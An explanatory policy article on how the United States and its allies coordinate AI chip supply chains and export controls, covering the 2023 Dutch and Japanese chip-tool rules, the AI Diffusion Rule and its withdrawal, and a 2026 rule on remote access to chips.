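# Allied coordination on AI safety, security and supply chains, and confidence-building measures for advanced AI

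## Who makes AI hardware and what powers Washington has over it

Allied coordination on artificial intelligence is the effort by the United States and its partners to align their rules on how companies build, test, protect and sell advanced AI. This is difficult because the industry is spread across several countries. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the strongest frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time. The chips and memory those models run on, and the machines used to make them, come largely from the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Neither Washington nor its partners can therefore run an AI hardware policy without the others.

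Governments have three separate matters to coordinate. Safety involves testing models and deciding on their release. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do most of this work. Security concerns theft, diversion and misuse, such as a spy copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a trader reselling chips to a prohibited buyer, or a criminal using a model to break into a bank. Supply chains concern who makes the hardware and who may buy it. Pax Silica, a coalition the US State Department launched in December 2025, deals with these supply-chain issues.

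A model can pass every safety test and still be stored on a server that a foreign intelligence service can break into. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) therefore treats sharing test results and protecting model weights as separate duties, and notes that in September 2024 no AI company had reached even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Britain matters a great deal for model testing but has no leading-edge chip factory, while the Netherlands matters far more for the chip supply chain than for testing. An ally can agree with Washington on one issue while opposing it on another.

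### From a design to a data centre

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia, the best-known seller, designs its accelerators in California but owns no factory, so other companies carry out every step of manufacturing.

Engineers start designing a chip by describing its circuit in code. Electronic design automation (EDA) programs then turn the code into a layout of billions of transistors and check it against the factory's rules. At the 3-nanometre generation there are more than 25,000 such rules, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026). (The nanometre figure is now a label for a generation of chips, with smaller numbers for newer ones.) The primer puts the combined market share of Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the US-based arm of a German group, at over 85%. In a 2025 forecast by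 the market researcher TrendForce, the three companies' shares add up to only 75%, probably because the two sources define the market differently. Customers rarely switch suppliers. The programs run in sequence, so a designer who replaces one must redo every step after it, and factories specify which checking programs they will accept. For the most advanced chips, a design mistake that reaches manufacturing costs $50–100 million and causes a delay of six to twelve months.

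The factory, or fab, then prints the design onto silicon wafers with light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer features. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines (TechInsights, *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*). Estimates of its share of the whole lithography market range from about 94% in 2024 (TrendForce, 2025) to about 83% in *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP on sales of chip-making tools to China. Its Japanese rivals, Canon and Nikon, compete mainly in older machines. The committee found that Chinese factories can make 7-nanometre chips on ASML's older DUV immersion machines, though with lower efficiency and yield, which is why so much of the argument among allies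 is about older equipment.

Before each exposure, the wafer needs a coat of photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. According to Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, four Japanese firms (JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm) supply about three-quarters of high-end photoresist and have a near-monopoly on the EUV kind. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has an interest in promoting Taiwan, but most of the book's figures come from market researchers. The market for machines that spread and develop the resist is even more concentrated. Tokyo Electron held 91% of it in 2025, according to a summary of the company's results by the investment researcher Envalith.

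Other tools deposit thin films on the wafer and etch the printed pattern into them, and the cycle repeats for each layer. The leading makers of these tools are Tokyo Electron and two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research. KLA, also American, makes the instruments that look for defects. These four companies and ASML account for 80–85% of the market for chip-making equipment, by the House committee's estimate. Fabs depend on the toolmakers for maintenance and repair long after buying a tool.

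Few companies can run a leading-edge fab. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took 75% of the world's contract chip-making revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year before, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. That figure includes older kinds of chip, so it probably understates TSMC's share of accelerator production. Samsung of South Korea, a distant second, was still struggling to raise the proportion of working chips from its newest process.

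An accelerator is of little use without memory fast enough to supply it with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) meets this need with stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, supplied more than four-fifths of it in the second quarter of 2026, and the American company Micron supplied the rest, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). SK Hynix's share fell from 64% to 50% in a year, but nearly all of that loss went to Samsung.

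Packaging joins processor and memory on a shared base. TSMC packages most accelerators itself, using a process it calls CoWoS. Demand for CoWoS has exceeded supply, and Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, reported that TSMC had raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month. Specialist contractors, of which Taiwan's ASE is by far the largest, handle simpler packaging. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then build most of the finished accelerators into servers, in plants from Taiwan to Mexico and Texas, and ship them to data centres owned mainly by American cloud companies.

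| Stage | Leading suppliers and their shares | Period | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Cadence (US) 32%, Synopsys (US) 30%, Siemens EDA (Germany) 13% | 2025, forecast | TrendForce |
| Chip-making tools of all kinds, share of the top ten firms' revenue | ASML (Netherlands) 25%, Applied Materials (US) 19%, Lam Research (US) 15%, Tokyo Electron (Japan) 12%, KLA (US) 9% | Third quarter 2025 | Tung |
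| Etching with gases ("dry etch") | Tokyo Electron (Japan) 23% | 2025 | Envalith |
| Contract manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) 75%, Samsung (South Korea) 6%, SMIC (China) 5%, UMC (Taiwan) 4%, GlobalFoundries (US) 3% | Third quarter 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) 50%, Samsung (South Korea) 33%, Micron (US) 18% | Second quarter 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
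| Contract packaging, share of the top ten firms' revenue | ASE (Taiwan) 45%, Amkor (US) 15%, JCET (China) 12% | 2024 | Tung |

### Dependence in both directions

A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that they can stop a buyer by refusing to sell. Supply is more concentrated in AI hardware than in nuclear technology. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Several of the tightest chokepoints are outside the United States. Without ASML, TSMC or the Korean memory makers, American AI companies would run out of new accelerators within months.

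But the companies at those chokepoints depend on American suppliers. ASML makes only about 15% of the more than 100,000 components in an EUV machine, TrendForce reports. The optics come from a single German supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT, and the light source from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. TSMC's customers design their chips with American software, and its fabs run on American deposition, etching and inspection tools. Boston Consulting Group's estimates for 2022, which Tung reproduces, give a rough sense of the US share at each stage. US companies accounted for 68% of the value added in design software and core intellectual property, 65% in the design of logic chips and 47% in manufacturing equipment. Only 10% of the value added in wafer fabrication, and 3% in assembly, testing and packaging, arose in the United States.

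Washington also has leverage outside the chip industry. It controls access to the American market, and the House committee proposes tariff reductions to induce the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their controls. Foreign companies and ministries also increasingly rely on American frontier models, though using that reliance as leverage can weaken it. Scott and Pan (2026), in *Allies and partners*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, describe a fear in Europe and elsewhere that the United States could switch off AI systems to force a diplomatic concession. They connect that fear to the drive for "digital sovereignty", meaning technology developed or at least controlled at home. They also list areas where the United States is weak and allies could fill the gap, including chip fabrication, high-bandwidth memory, open-source models and critical minerals.

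China complicates the bargain because it is a major customer of the five big toolmakers, which sold it $38 billion of products and services in 2024, 39% of their combined revenue. China accounted for 36% of ASML's machine sales. An allied government that restricts those sales reduces its own companies' income. If Washington restricts only American companies, foreign competitors may take the orders, which trade lawyers call backfill. The House committee believes this has happened, because ASML and Tokyo Electron substantially increased their revenue from Chinese companies on US restriction lists while US controls on American toolmakers grew stricter. But Chinese fabs were buying more of nearly everything in those years, so the committee's figures do not show how much of that business American firms would otherwise have won.

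### The American legal tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the country's export controls on commercial technology. It has five main tools, and US law does not require it to contact an allied government before using any of them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 includes a statement of policy that controls work best when several countries apply them, but this gives allies no right to a hearing.

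The basic instrument is the licence, which permits an exporter to ship a particular item to a particular buyer. BIS publishes rules on which items, destinations, users and uses need one, and decides on applications together with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Each rule has a licensing policy. "Presumption of denial" means that BIS will almost always refuse, while "case by case" means that it may approve. For example, when BIS restricted exports to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in December 2020, it presumed denial only for tools uniquely required for the most advanced chips. The House committee found that one toolmaker then filed 196 applications over four years to supply SMIC and its affiliates, of which BIS approved 110 and denied 22. The rest were pending or returned without a decision.

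BIS can put a company on the Entity List when that particular buyer worries the government, even if the items it buys would be harmless in most hands. Suppliers then need a licence to send the company items under US jurisdiction, including many they could otherwise ship freely. A committee of US departments decides on additions, and allies have no seat on it. The list has two well-known weaknesses. First, a Chinese group can move its purchases to a company that BIS has not listed yet. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam Research's sales to already restricted customers fell by $900 million, while its sales to firms that the House committee regards as their substitutes rose by $2 billion. The House committee does not allege any breach of law. Second, the licence requirement covers only items under US jurisdiction. When BIS listed several Chinese chipmakers in December 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron had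 no general legal duty to stop supplying them from the Netherlands and Japan.

Two further tools address that limit. Both are extraterritorial controls, rules by which one state restricts what foreign companies sell from their own countries.

Under the de minimis threshold, a foreign-made product is subject to US export rules if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, normally 25%, or 10% for countries under broad embargo such as Iran. Suppose a Dutch machine sells for $50 million and contains $10 million of American parts that would need a licence for China. The share is 20%, so the machine is not covered under this threshold. If BIS lowers the threshold for that type of machine to zero, as it has for some chip-making equipment, a single controlled part is enough to make the machine subject to US rules. BIS can make that change by regulation, without foreign governments'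 agreement, and a manufacturer can respond by redesigning the machine without the American parts.

The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) extends US jurisdiction to foreign-made goods produced with American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. Manufacturers therefore can't avoid the rule by designing those parts out. A version that BIS issued in December 2024 covers foreign chip-making tools that contain an integrated circuit made with American technology or software. Because American software and equipment are used to make practically every modern chip, and every complex tool contains chips, the House committee concludes that BIS can apply the rule to virtually any such tool in the world.

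BIS has so far used that reach sparingly against its closest partners. For example, it exempted most ASML exports from the Netherlands, which gives the two governments something to bargain over. But BIS grants exemptions by its own regulation and can withdraw them the same way. The House committee recommends trying diplomacy first and using the FDPR if diplomacy fails. The MATCH Act, a bill on allied chip-tool controls, would write that approach into law.

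The quickest and least visible tool is the is-informed letter. BIS writes to tell a company that it now needs a licence to send a certain product to a certain destination. The requirement binds that company at once, with no public rule. Nvidia received such a letter in August 2022 about its A100 and H100 accelerators and had to tell its investors. In May 2025 BIS sent letters about sales to China to the big chip-design software companies, including Siemens EDA, and withdrew them some weeks later. An allied government may learn of a letter from a stock-exchange filing, even when it affects a company owned by a group from that government's own country.

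Washington has fairly strong practical reasons to talk to allies, even if the law lets it act alone. American officials cannot search a warehouse in Veldhoven or Tokyo. They can threaten a foreign company with fines or the loss of American parts, but such threats work less well than Dutch or Japanese customs officers enforcing their own countries' laws. Even the House committee, which is ready to see the FDPR used, writes that its proposed controls "would work most effectively if applied directly by our allies".

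### Notification, consultation and agreement

"Working with allies" can mean notifying them of a decision, consulting them while it can still change, or making it only with their agreement.

Suppose BIS plans to end the Dutch exemption from the FDPR. If it calls The Hague the evening before publication, it is only notifying the Dutch government. If it sends a draft two months ahead and is prepared to change it after hearing Dutch objections, it is consulting. Agreement would require BIS to hold the rule back until the Dutch government accepts it or passes an equivalent of its own. The number of meetings is weak evidence of which of these took place, because officials can meet for a year about a text that nobody intends to change.

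Involving allies more usually takes more time. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the Dutch and Japanese governments in October 2024 that joint controls would lose their effect if each update took a year or more, since Chinese buyers use the interval to stockpile. The committee's data partly support this. Chinese orders for ASML's NXT:1980i, an older DUV machine that most Chinese fabs could still buy, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Scott and Pan argue that allies already doubt American intentions, and that the United States should present itself as a reliable partner, with joint contingency plans and assurances that services will continue through a political crisis. Controls on chip-making tools need both speed and reliability, because buyers can stockpile before the controls take effect and foreign officials have to enforce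 them for years.

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step that makes one state less likely to misread another, such as a hotline, advance notice or shared data. It does not limit what either state may possess.

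## The chip-tool agreement with the Netherlands and Japan, 2022–2024

On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require licences for advanced chip-making tools bound for China. The Netherlands and Japan had no matching rules at the time, but both brought them into force within eleven months, after talks with Washington. Much of the later friction over chip tools stems from what the Dutch and Japanese rules left out.

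### The American rules of October 2022

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted Chinese chip-making in three ways. It required a licence to send eleven types of deposition machine anywhere in China, each type defined by what it can do, such as filling narrow holes with tungsten or cobalt without leaving gaps. Suppliers also needed a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, even an ordinary one, if they knew it was going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. From 12 October, Americans needed a licence to ship or service even foreign-made equipment for such a factory, so an American engineer employed by ASML or Tokyo Electron could no longer repair a machine there without one.

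BIS applied a presumption of denial to most licence applications, but decided case by case on those for Chinese plants owned by companies from the United States and friendly countries. It justified the rules by pointing to China's military modernisation, nuclear weapons programme and surveillance of its citizens. It skipped the usual comment period, citing urgency, and accepted comments until 12 December, when the rules were already in force.

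BIS called the new controls "unilateral" and promised to replace them if an international export-control regime adopted equivalents. That was unlikely because the relevant regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus and Russia is a member. Liesje Schreinemacher, then Dutch trade minister, gave the same reason when she told parliament in a letter of 8 March 2023 that the chance of consensus was small (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). Without consensus, each ally would have to write its own rule.

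### What each government wanted

Washington called on Japan and the Netherlands to take similar steps, Arab News (2023) reported. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish its terms. In March, Schreinemacher wrote only of talks with unnamed "international partners". Each side's promises have to be inferred from the rules that followed.

The United States wanted to keep Chinese factories from making advanced chips and to stop foreign toolmakers from taking the orders that American ones had to refuse. Judging by the later rules, in return for Dutch and Japanese cooperation it accepted narrower control lists than its own, left most licensing decisions to the Dutch and Japanese governments, and tolerated continued servicing of chip tools.

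The Dutch government had set out three aims in December 2022: to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted military uses, avoid long-term strategic dependence, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. Preserving that leadership can be a reason to allow sales as well as to block them, since sales pay for research. Schreinemacher told parliament that the government had chosen its measures "surgically" to avoid disrupting supply chains, and had taken fair competition into account. EU law lets other member states adopt one member's national controls, but she doubted that many would, because few of them have companies that make chipmaking machines.

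Japan presented its rules as a way to prevent military use and to supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to CISTEC (2023), a Japanese export-control centre, the trade ministry acted after exchanging views with allies and like-minded countries. Japan had a lot of business at stake. By 2024 Tokyo Electron was earning up to 44% of its revenue in China, according to a US House committee investigation cited in Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

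Neither ally named China in its rules. *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) quotes the Dutch minister describing hers as "country-neutral". If the wording was meant to avoid retaliation, it may not have worked. In July 2023 Beijing announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two minerals used in chips, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) treated them as potentially related to the Dutch measure. The fear of lost sales may have been exaggerated. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in November 2022 that if China were shut out, chip factories would be built elsewhere and ASML's outlook for 2030 would hardly change.

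### The Japanese and Dutch lists

Japan moved first. Its trade ministry, METI, published a draft ordinance on 31 March 2023 and the final version on 23 May, and the controls took effect on 23 July (METI 2023). They cover 23 items, which Baker McKenzie's *Japan announces amendment of export control regulations on additional semiconductor-related items* (2023) divides into eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for annealing (heat treatment) and inspection. The list covers more steps of chip-making than the American list of October 2022, which added only deposition tools. The controls apply to every destination, but exporters need individual permits for China and can use a simplified procedure for 42 countries and regions, according to Jiji Press (2023).

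The Dutch order appeared in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, on 30 June 2023 and took effect on 1 September. The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) lists lithography machines, three kinds of deposition equipment, the pellicles (thin protective films) used in EUV lithography, and the machines that make those pellicles. The deposition items affected a second Dutch company, ASM International.

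For lithography, the ministry set two numerical limits. A machine using light of 193 nanometres or longer needs a licence if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less and can align one layer with another to within 1.50 nanometres. The ministry calculates feature size with a fixed factor of 0.25:

feature size = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. For an immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35, this gives 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. Older and newer immersion machines are both below 45 nanometres, so the alignment limit separates them. ASML's NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i needed a Dutch licence. The slightly less precise NXT:1970i and 1980i did not, even though Chinese factories can use them for 7-nanometre chips.

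The ministry expected only 24 applications at the start and 20 a year afterwards. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported that ASML did not expect the order to change its 2023 revenue forecasts.

BIS already required a licence to send the two older models to certain advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government added the models to its own list. Officials stressed that they would judge applications case by case and that "this is not an export ban" (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). The new order took effect the day after publication, whereas the 2023 order had given buyers two months' notice.

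### The exemption of December 2024

In December 2024 BIS extended its Foreign Direct Product Rule to chip-making tools from South Korea, Malaysia, Israel and other countries, including tools from local subsidiaries of American, Japanese and Dutch companies. It exempted 33 countries, among them Japan and the Netherlands, which already had similar China-wide controls on the most advanced tools. In return for their cooperation, both allies kept control over their own export decisions. South Korea, also a US ally, had no similar control list and was not exempted.

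But the exemption also covered sales to companies on the Entity List, and the House Select Committee on the CCP found that no ally had matched the US restrictions, which applied to all tools and services supplied to those companies.

Both allies updated their lists soon afterwards. The Netherlands published an amendment in the Staatscourant on 15 January 2025, and it took effect on 1 April. Japan proposed tighter controls on items including testing and measuring equipment and design software, and these took effect on 28 May. CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* translates the proposed controls. After the American rules of October 2022, Japan had taken nine and a half months to bring its own into force, and the Netherlands almost eleven. This time both did so within six months, though the lists still did not match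 item for item.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Eleven deposition types added in October 2022; more than three dozen advanced tools and components in all by 2025 | Newest immersion machines, three kinds of deposition tool and EUV pellicles from 2023; older immersion machines from September 2024 | 23 items in six process steps from 2023; more from May 2025 |
| Destinations | China, under the October 2022 rules | All countries outside the EU | All countries, with a simplified procedure for 42 countries and regions |
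| Companies | Entity List, plus any Chinese factory making advanced chips | Limits on some tools for some users | Limits on some tools for some users |
| Servicing | Americans need a licence to service any tool in an advanced Chinese factory | Allowed, but special parts for listed machines need an export licence | Allowed |

### How backfill works: an illustrative example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese factories buy 100 etching machines a year at $10 million each, 50 from an American company, 30 from a Japanese company and 20 from a Dutch company. Suppose also that the machines are interchangeable, and that the Japanese and Dutch companies could together build 40 more a year if they had the orders.

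| Who restricts sales | Machines delivered | Machines denied | American company | Japanese company | Dutch company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | no change | no change | no change |
| United States alone | 90 | 10 | loses $500 million | gains $250 million | gains $150 million |
| All three | 0 | 100 | loses $500 million | loses $300 million | loses $200 million |

The American company loses the same amount whether or not the allies join the controls. The United States loses $50 million in sales for each machine it denies to China when it acts alone, while the three countries together lose $10 million per machine when they all take part. The table also shows why allies hesitate, since joining turns a $400 million gain for their companies into a $500 million loss.

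The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the foreign companies had no spare capacity, American controls alone would deny 50 machines. If a product has only one supplier, as EUV lithography does, no other company can backfill, and that supplier's government decides whether the product can be sold. Chinese suppliers can also fill part of the gap. They held 14% of their home market for chip-making tools in 2023, up from 6% in 2020, according to the House committee, though they had no commercially viable DUV machine.

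### What the toolmakers sold

The five big toolmakers' sales to China grew quickly while the controls took shape, according to the House committee's figures. The figures follow the companies' financial years. Those for 2022, except ASML's, are calculated from the committee's published growth rates.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Five toolmakers' sales to China | about $23 billion | $38 billion |
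| China's share of their revenue | about 25% | 39% |
| China's share of ASML's immersion machines, by number | 26% | 70% |
| American toolmakers' sales to Chinese companies already on a US restriction list | about $1.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to such companies | under $1.4 billion | $4.2 billion |

Backfill can explain only a fraction of the increase in Dutch and Japanese sales to restricted companies. The last two rows show that these sales rose by at least $2.8 billion, while American sales fell by about $1 billion. But ASML, which has no serious American competitor in lithography, accounted for $2.98 billion of the 2024 total. Tokyo Electron, which competes with American companies outside its near-monopoly in photoresist equipment, sold $1.23 billion.

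Some toolmakers gave the committee another explanation. Customers outside China had cut their investment in 2023, so the companies used the free capacity to ship Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. This is plausible for 2023 but less convincing for 2024, when China's share of ASML's immersion machines rose again, from 45% to 70%.

The committee had 2025 data only up to March or April. ASML earned 24% of its revenue in China in the first quarter, down from 36% in 2024. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies were running below their 2024 level but above their 2022 level. A few months of data are not enough to show whether this was a lasting decline or a pause after the December 2024 rules.

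### Did patience pay?

Supporters of the slow approach can cite ASML's Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and 2100i, which fell to zero in 2024 after the Dutch controls took effect and Dutch officials enforced them on Dutch soil. American rules alone had not stopped those sales in late 2022 or most of 2023. The committee wants much tougher controls, but it credits American, Dutch and Japanese rules together with helping to limit China's advanced production. It cites a US government estimate that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, when American companies were expected to deploy over 14 million in the United States. One outside analysis put Huawei's output as high as 800,000. The effect of the 2023 understanding is hard to isolate because the Dutch were already refusing to let ASML sell EUV machines to China, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory also held Huawei back.

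The agreement's narrow scope probably did more damage than the eleven months it took, although a broader list might have been harder for The Hague to accept. Critics say the months of talks gave Chinese companies time to buy, and there is some evidence for this. Chinese chipmakers stockpiled Japanese supplies before Tokyo announced its controls, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Washington Times (2023), and they could order ASML's newest immersion machines until the Dutch rules took effect. But the larger surge in buying came in 2024, when the Dutch controls were already in force and Chinese factories were buying the NXT:1980i because the 2023 list had left it out. A faster agreement on the same list would also have left that machine on sale.

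The servicing gap has lasted much longer. In 2026, ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reported that ASML and Tokyo Electron could still maintain advanced tools in Chinese factories where American toolmakers could not. Some members of Congress want to end this difference by statute. Both companies keep full-time staff at the factories to calibrate machines and change parts, and some experts told ChinaTalk that the tools would stop working within a year without them. But most of those engineers are Chinese and locally hired, and could go to work for the factories. Parts are harder to replace, especially for lithography machines. The Dutch government already has some control over these parts, since its 2023 order requires a licence to export those specially designed for the machines on its list.

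## The AI Diffusion Rule and conditions on chips abroad

The agreement with the Netherlands and Japan covered chipmaking machines. Other American rules govern who may buy the finished accelerators, which most allies buy rather than supply. Until 2025, BIS required licences for these chips mainly when they went to China and a few dozen other countries, including the Gulf states. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule extended the licence requirement worldwide but exempted some buyers, largely based on their country. BIS never enforced it, but the debate over it shaped later policy.

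### Three groups of countries

The top group consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Exporters could ship chips to companies from these places without a licence. The bottom group was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, for which BIS would continue to presume that licence applications should be denied. The middle group was all the other countries, well over a hundred of them.

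Each middle-group country had an allocation of chips. BIS would presume approval of licence applications until the country reached its allocation, and refuse them afterwards. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* puts the allocation at 50,000 accelerators per country, which a government could double by signing an agreement with the US government.

The legal unit was total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 manages about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second:

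TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The allocation for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Because newer chips are more powerful, about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s would have used it up.

Data-centre operators could avoid the national cap by obtaining trusted status. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes two routes. A universal authorisation, open to companies from the United States and certain allied countries, let the holder build almost anywhere without further licences. The holder had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could install no more than 7% in any other single country. American holders also had to keep half of their chips in the United States. A national authorisation, open to companies from any country not under embargo, covered specified locations and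 had its own limit in each country, separate from the national allocation.

Trusted operators had to meet security conditions, such as the US government's FedRAMP High standard for cloud security. Most of the rule was to apply from 15 May 2025, but operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet the baseline security obligations, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

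Under the rule, exporters would also need a licence to send many countries the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more. This control did not apply to models whose weights anyone could download, or to closed models weaker than the best downloadable ones. It covered some models trained abroad, if the developer had used chips made with American technology. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could still place their own models in data centres in middle-group countries without a licence.

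Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that BIS wanted to keep the training of the largest models in trusted countries, and to make other countries dependent on American infrastructure before China could offer an alternative.

### An example: 60,000 chips in Portugal

Suppose a data centre in Portugal, a middle-group country, needs 60,000 H100s. That is 950 million TPP, a fifth more than the national allocation.

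| Route | Would 60,000 chips be possible? |
|---|---|
| Exemption for small orders | No. It covers only about 1,700 chips |
| Ordinary licences | Only the first 50,000, and only if no other buyer in Portugal has used any of the allocation |
| Ordinary licences after an agreement between Lisbon and Washington | Yes, if other buyers have taken no more than 40,000 of the 100,000 |
| National authorisation for a Portuguese operator | Yes, once its own limit is high enough. The White House said this would reach about 320,000 chips over two years |
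| Universal authorisation for an American operator | Yes, if the operator has at least 857,000 controlled chips worldwide |

The last figure comes from the 7% limit, since 60,000 ÷ 0.07 is about 857,000. An American company of that size would have to keep about 643,000 chips in the United States and allied countries, at least 429,000 of them at home. Only the largest cloud companies could use this route. A Portuguese operator would have to accept American security rules or wait for its government to make a deal. If the operator then wanted its own copy of a closed American frontier model, it would need another licence for the weights, but the American developer could run the same model in the same building without that licence.

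### The countries in the middle

The top group included ten EU members. The other 17 were in the middle group, and 14 of them belong to NATO, among them Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states. Israel, Switzerland, Singapore and India were also in the middle group.

The European Commission objected the same day. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, and Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said in a joint statement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) warned of a world divided into AI "haves" and "have nots" by countries' willingness to side with Washington against Beijing.

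Virkkunen and Šefčovič said they had already shared their concerns with the Biden administration, so Brussels knew about the plan before it appeared. But their objections evidently did not get the other 17 EU members into the top group. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes a "broad interagency process", but this took place among American departments. BIS invited public comments only when it published the rule, and BIS (2025) records 67. For most middle-group governments this was closer to notification than consultation, although the four months before compliance gave them time to lobby the next administration.

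### Withdrawal, and deals with single governments

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it "in the future", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. BIS argued mainly that the rule would have burdened American companies and held back innovation, and that it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The second argument was essentially the Commission's complaint. American chip and cloud companies had also protested, and it is hard to tell whose objections mattered more.

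Trump landed in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, and his administration began negotiating chip sales with one government at a time. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Either purchase would have been well above the rule's 2025 allocation for a whole country. The conditions of a bilateral deal can be tailored to the buyer, but other governments have no published standard to meet and may suspect that approval also depends on investment or diplomatic favours.

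In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, the sales side of the same policy. The program promotes "full-stack" packages of hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications, which must still comply with export controls (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025)). At a summit in India in 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, added financing through the World Bank and two American agencies, a corps of technical volunteers, and a scheme to include partner countries' leading AI companies in the American packages. Scott and Pan recommend that Washington write the security standards for such exports with its allies.

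The promised replacement rule took much longer. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The old rule was still in the regulations but unenforced, and companies disagreed about which licences they needed. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies might have acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. On 31 May, BIS (2026) issued guidance that companies with a Chinese parent needed a licence wherever they were located, and that this requirement predated the Diffusion Rule.

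### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The guidance did not address renting chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore lawfully rent one abroad. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives several examples. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. In Japan, Tencent secured the use of 15,000 B200s from a local cloud company under a $1.2 billion contract.

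The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses renting by controlling the supply of chips. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or another embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. That threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Tencent's Japanese order is about 45 times the threshold, and even INF Tech's is about seven times.

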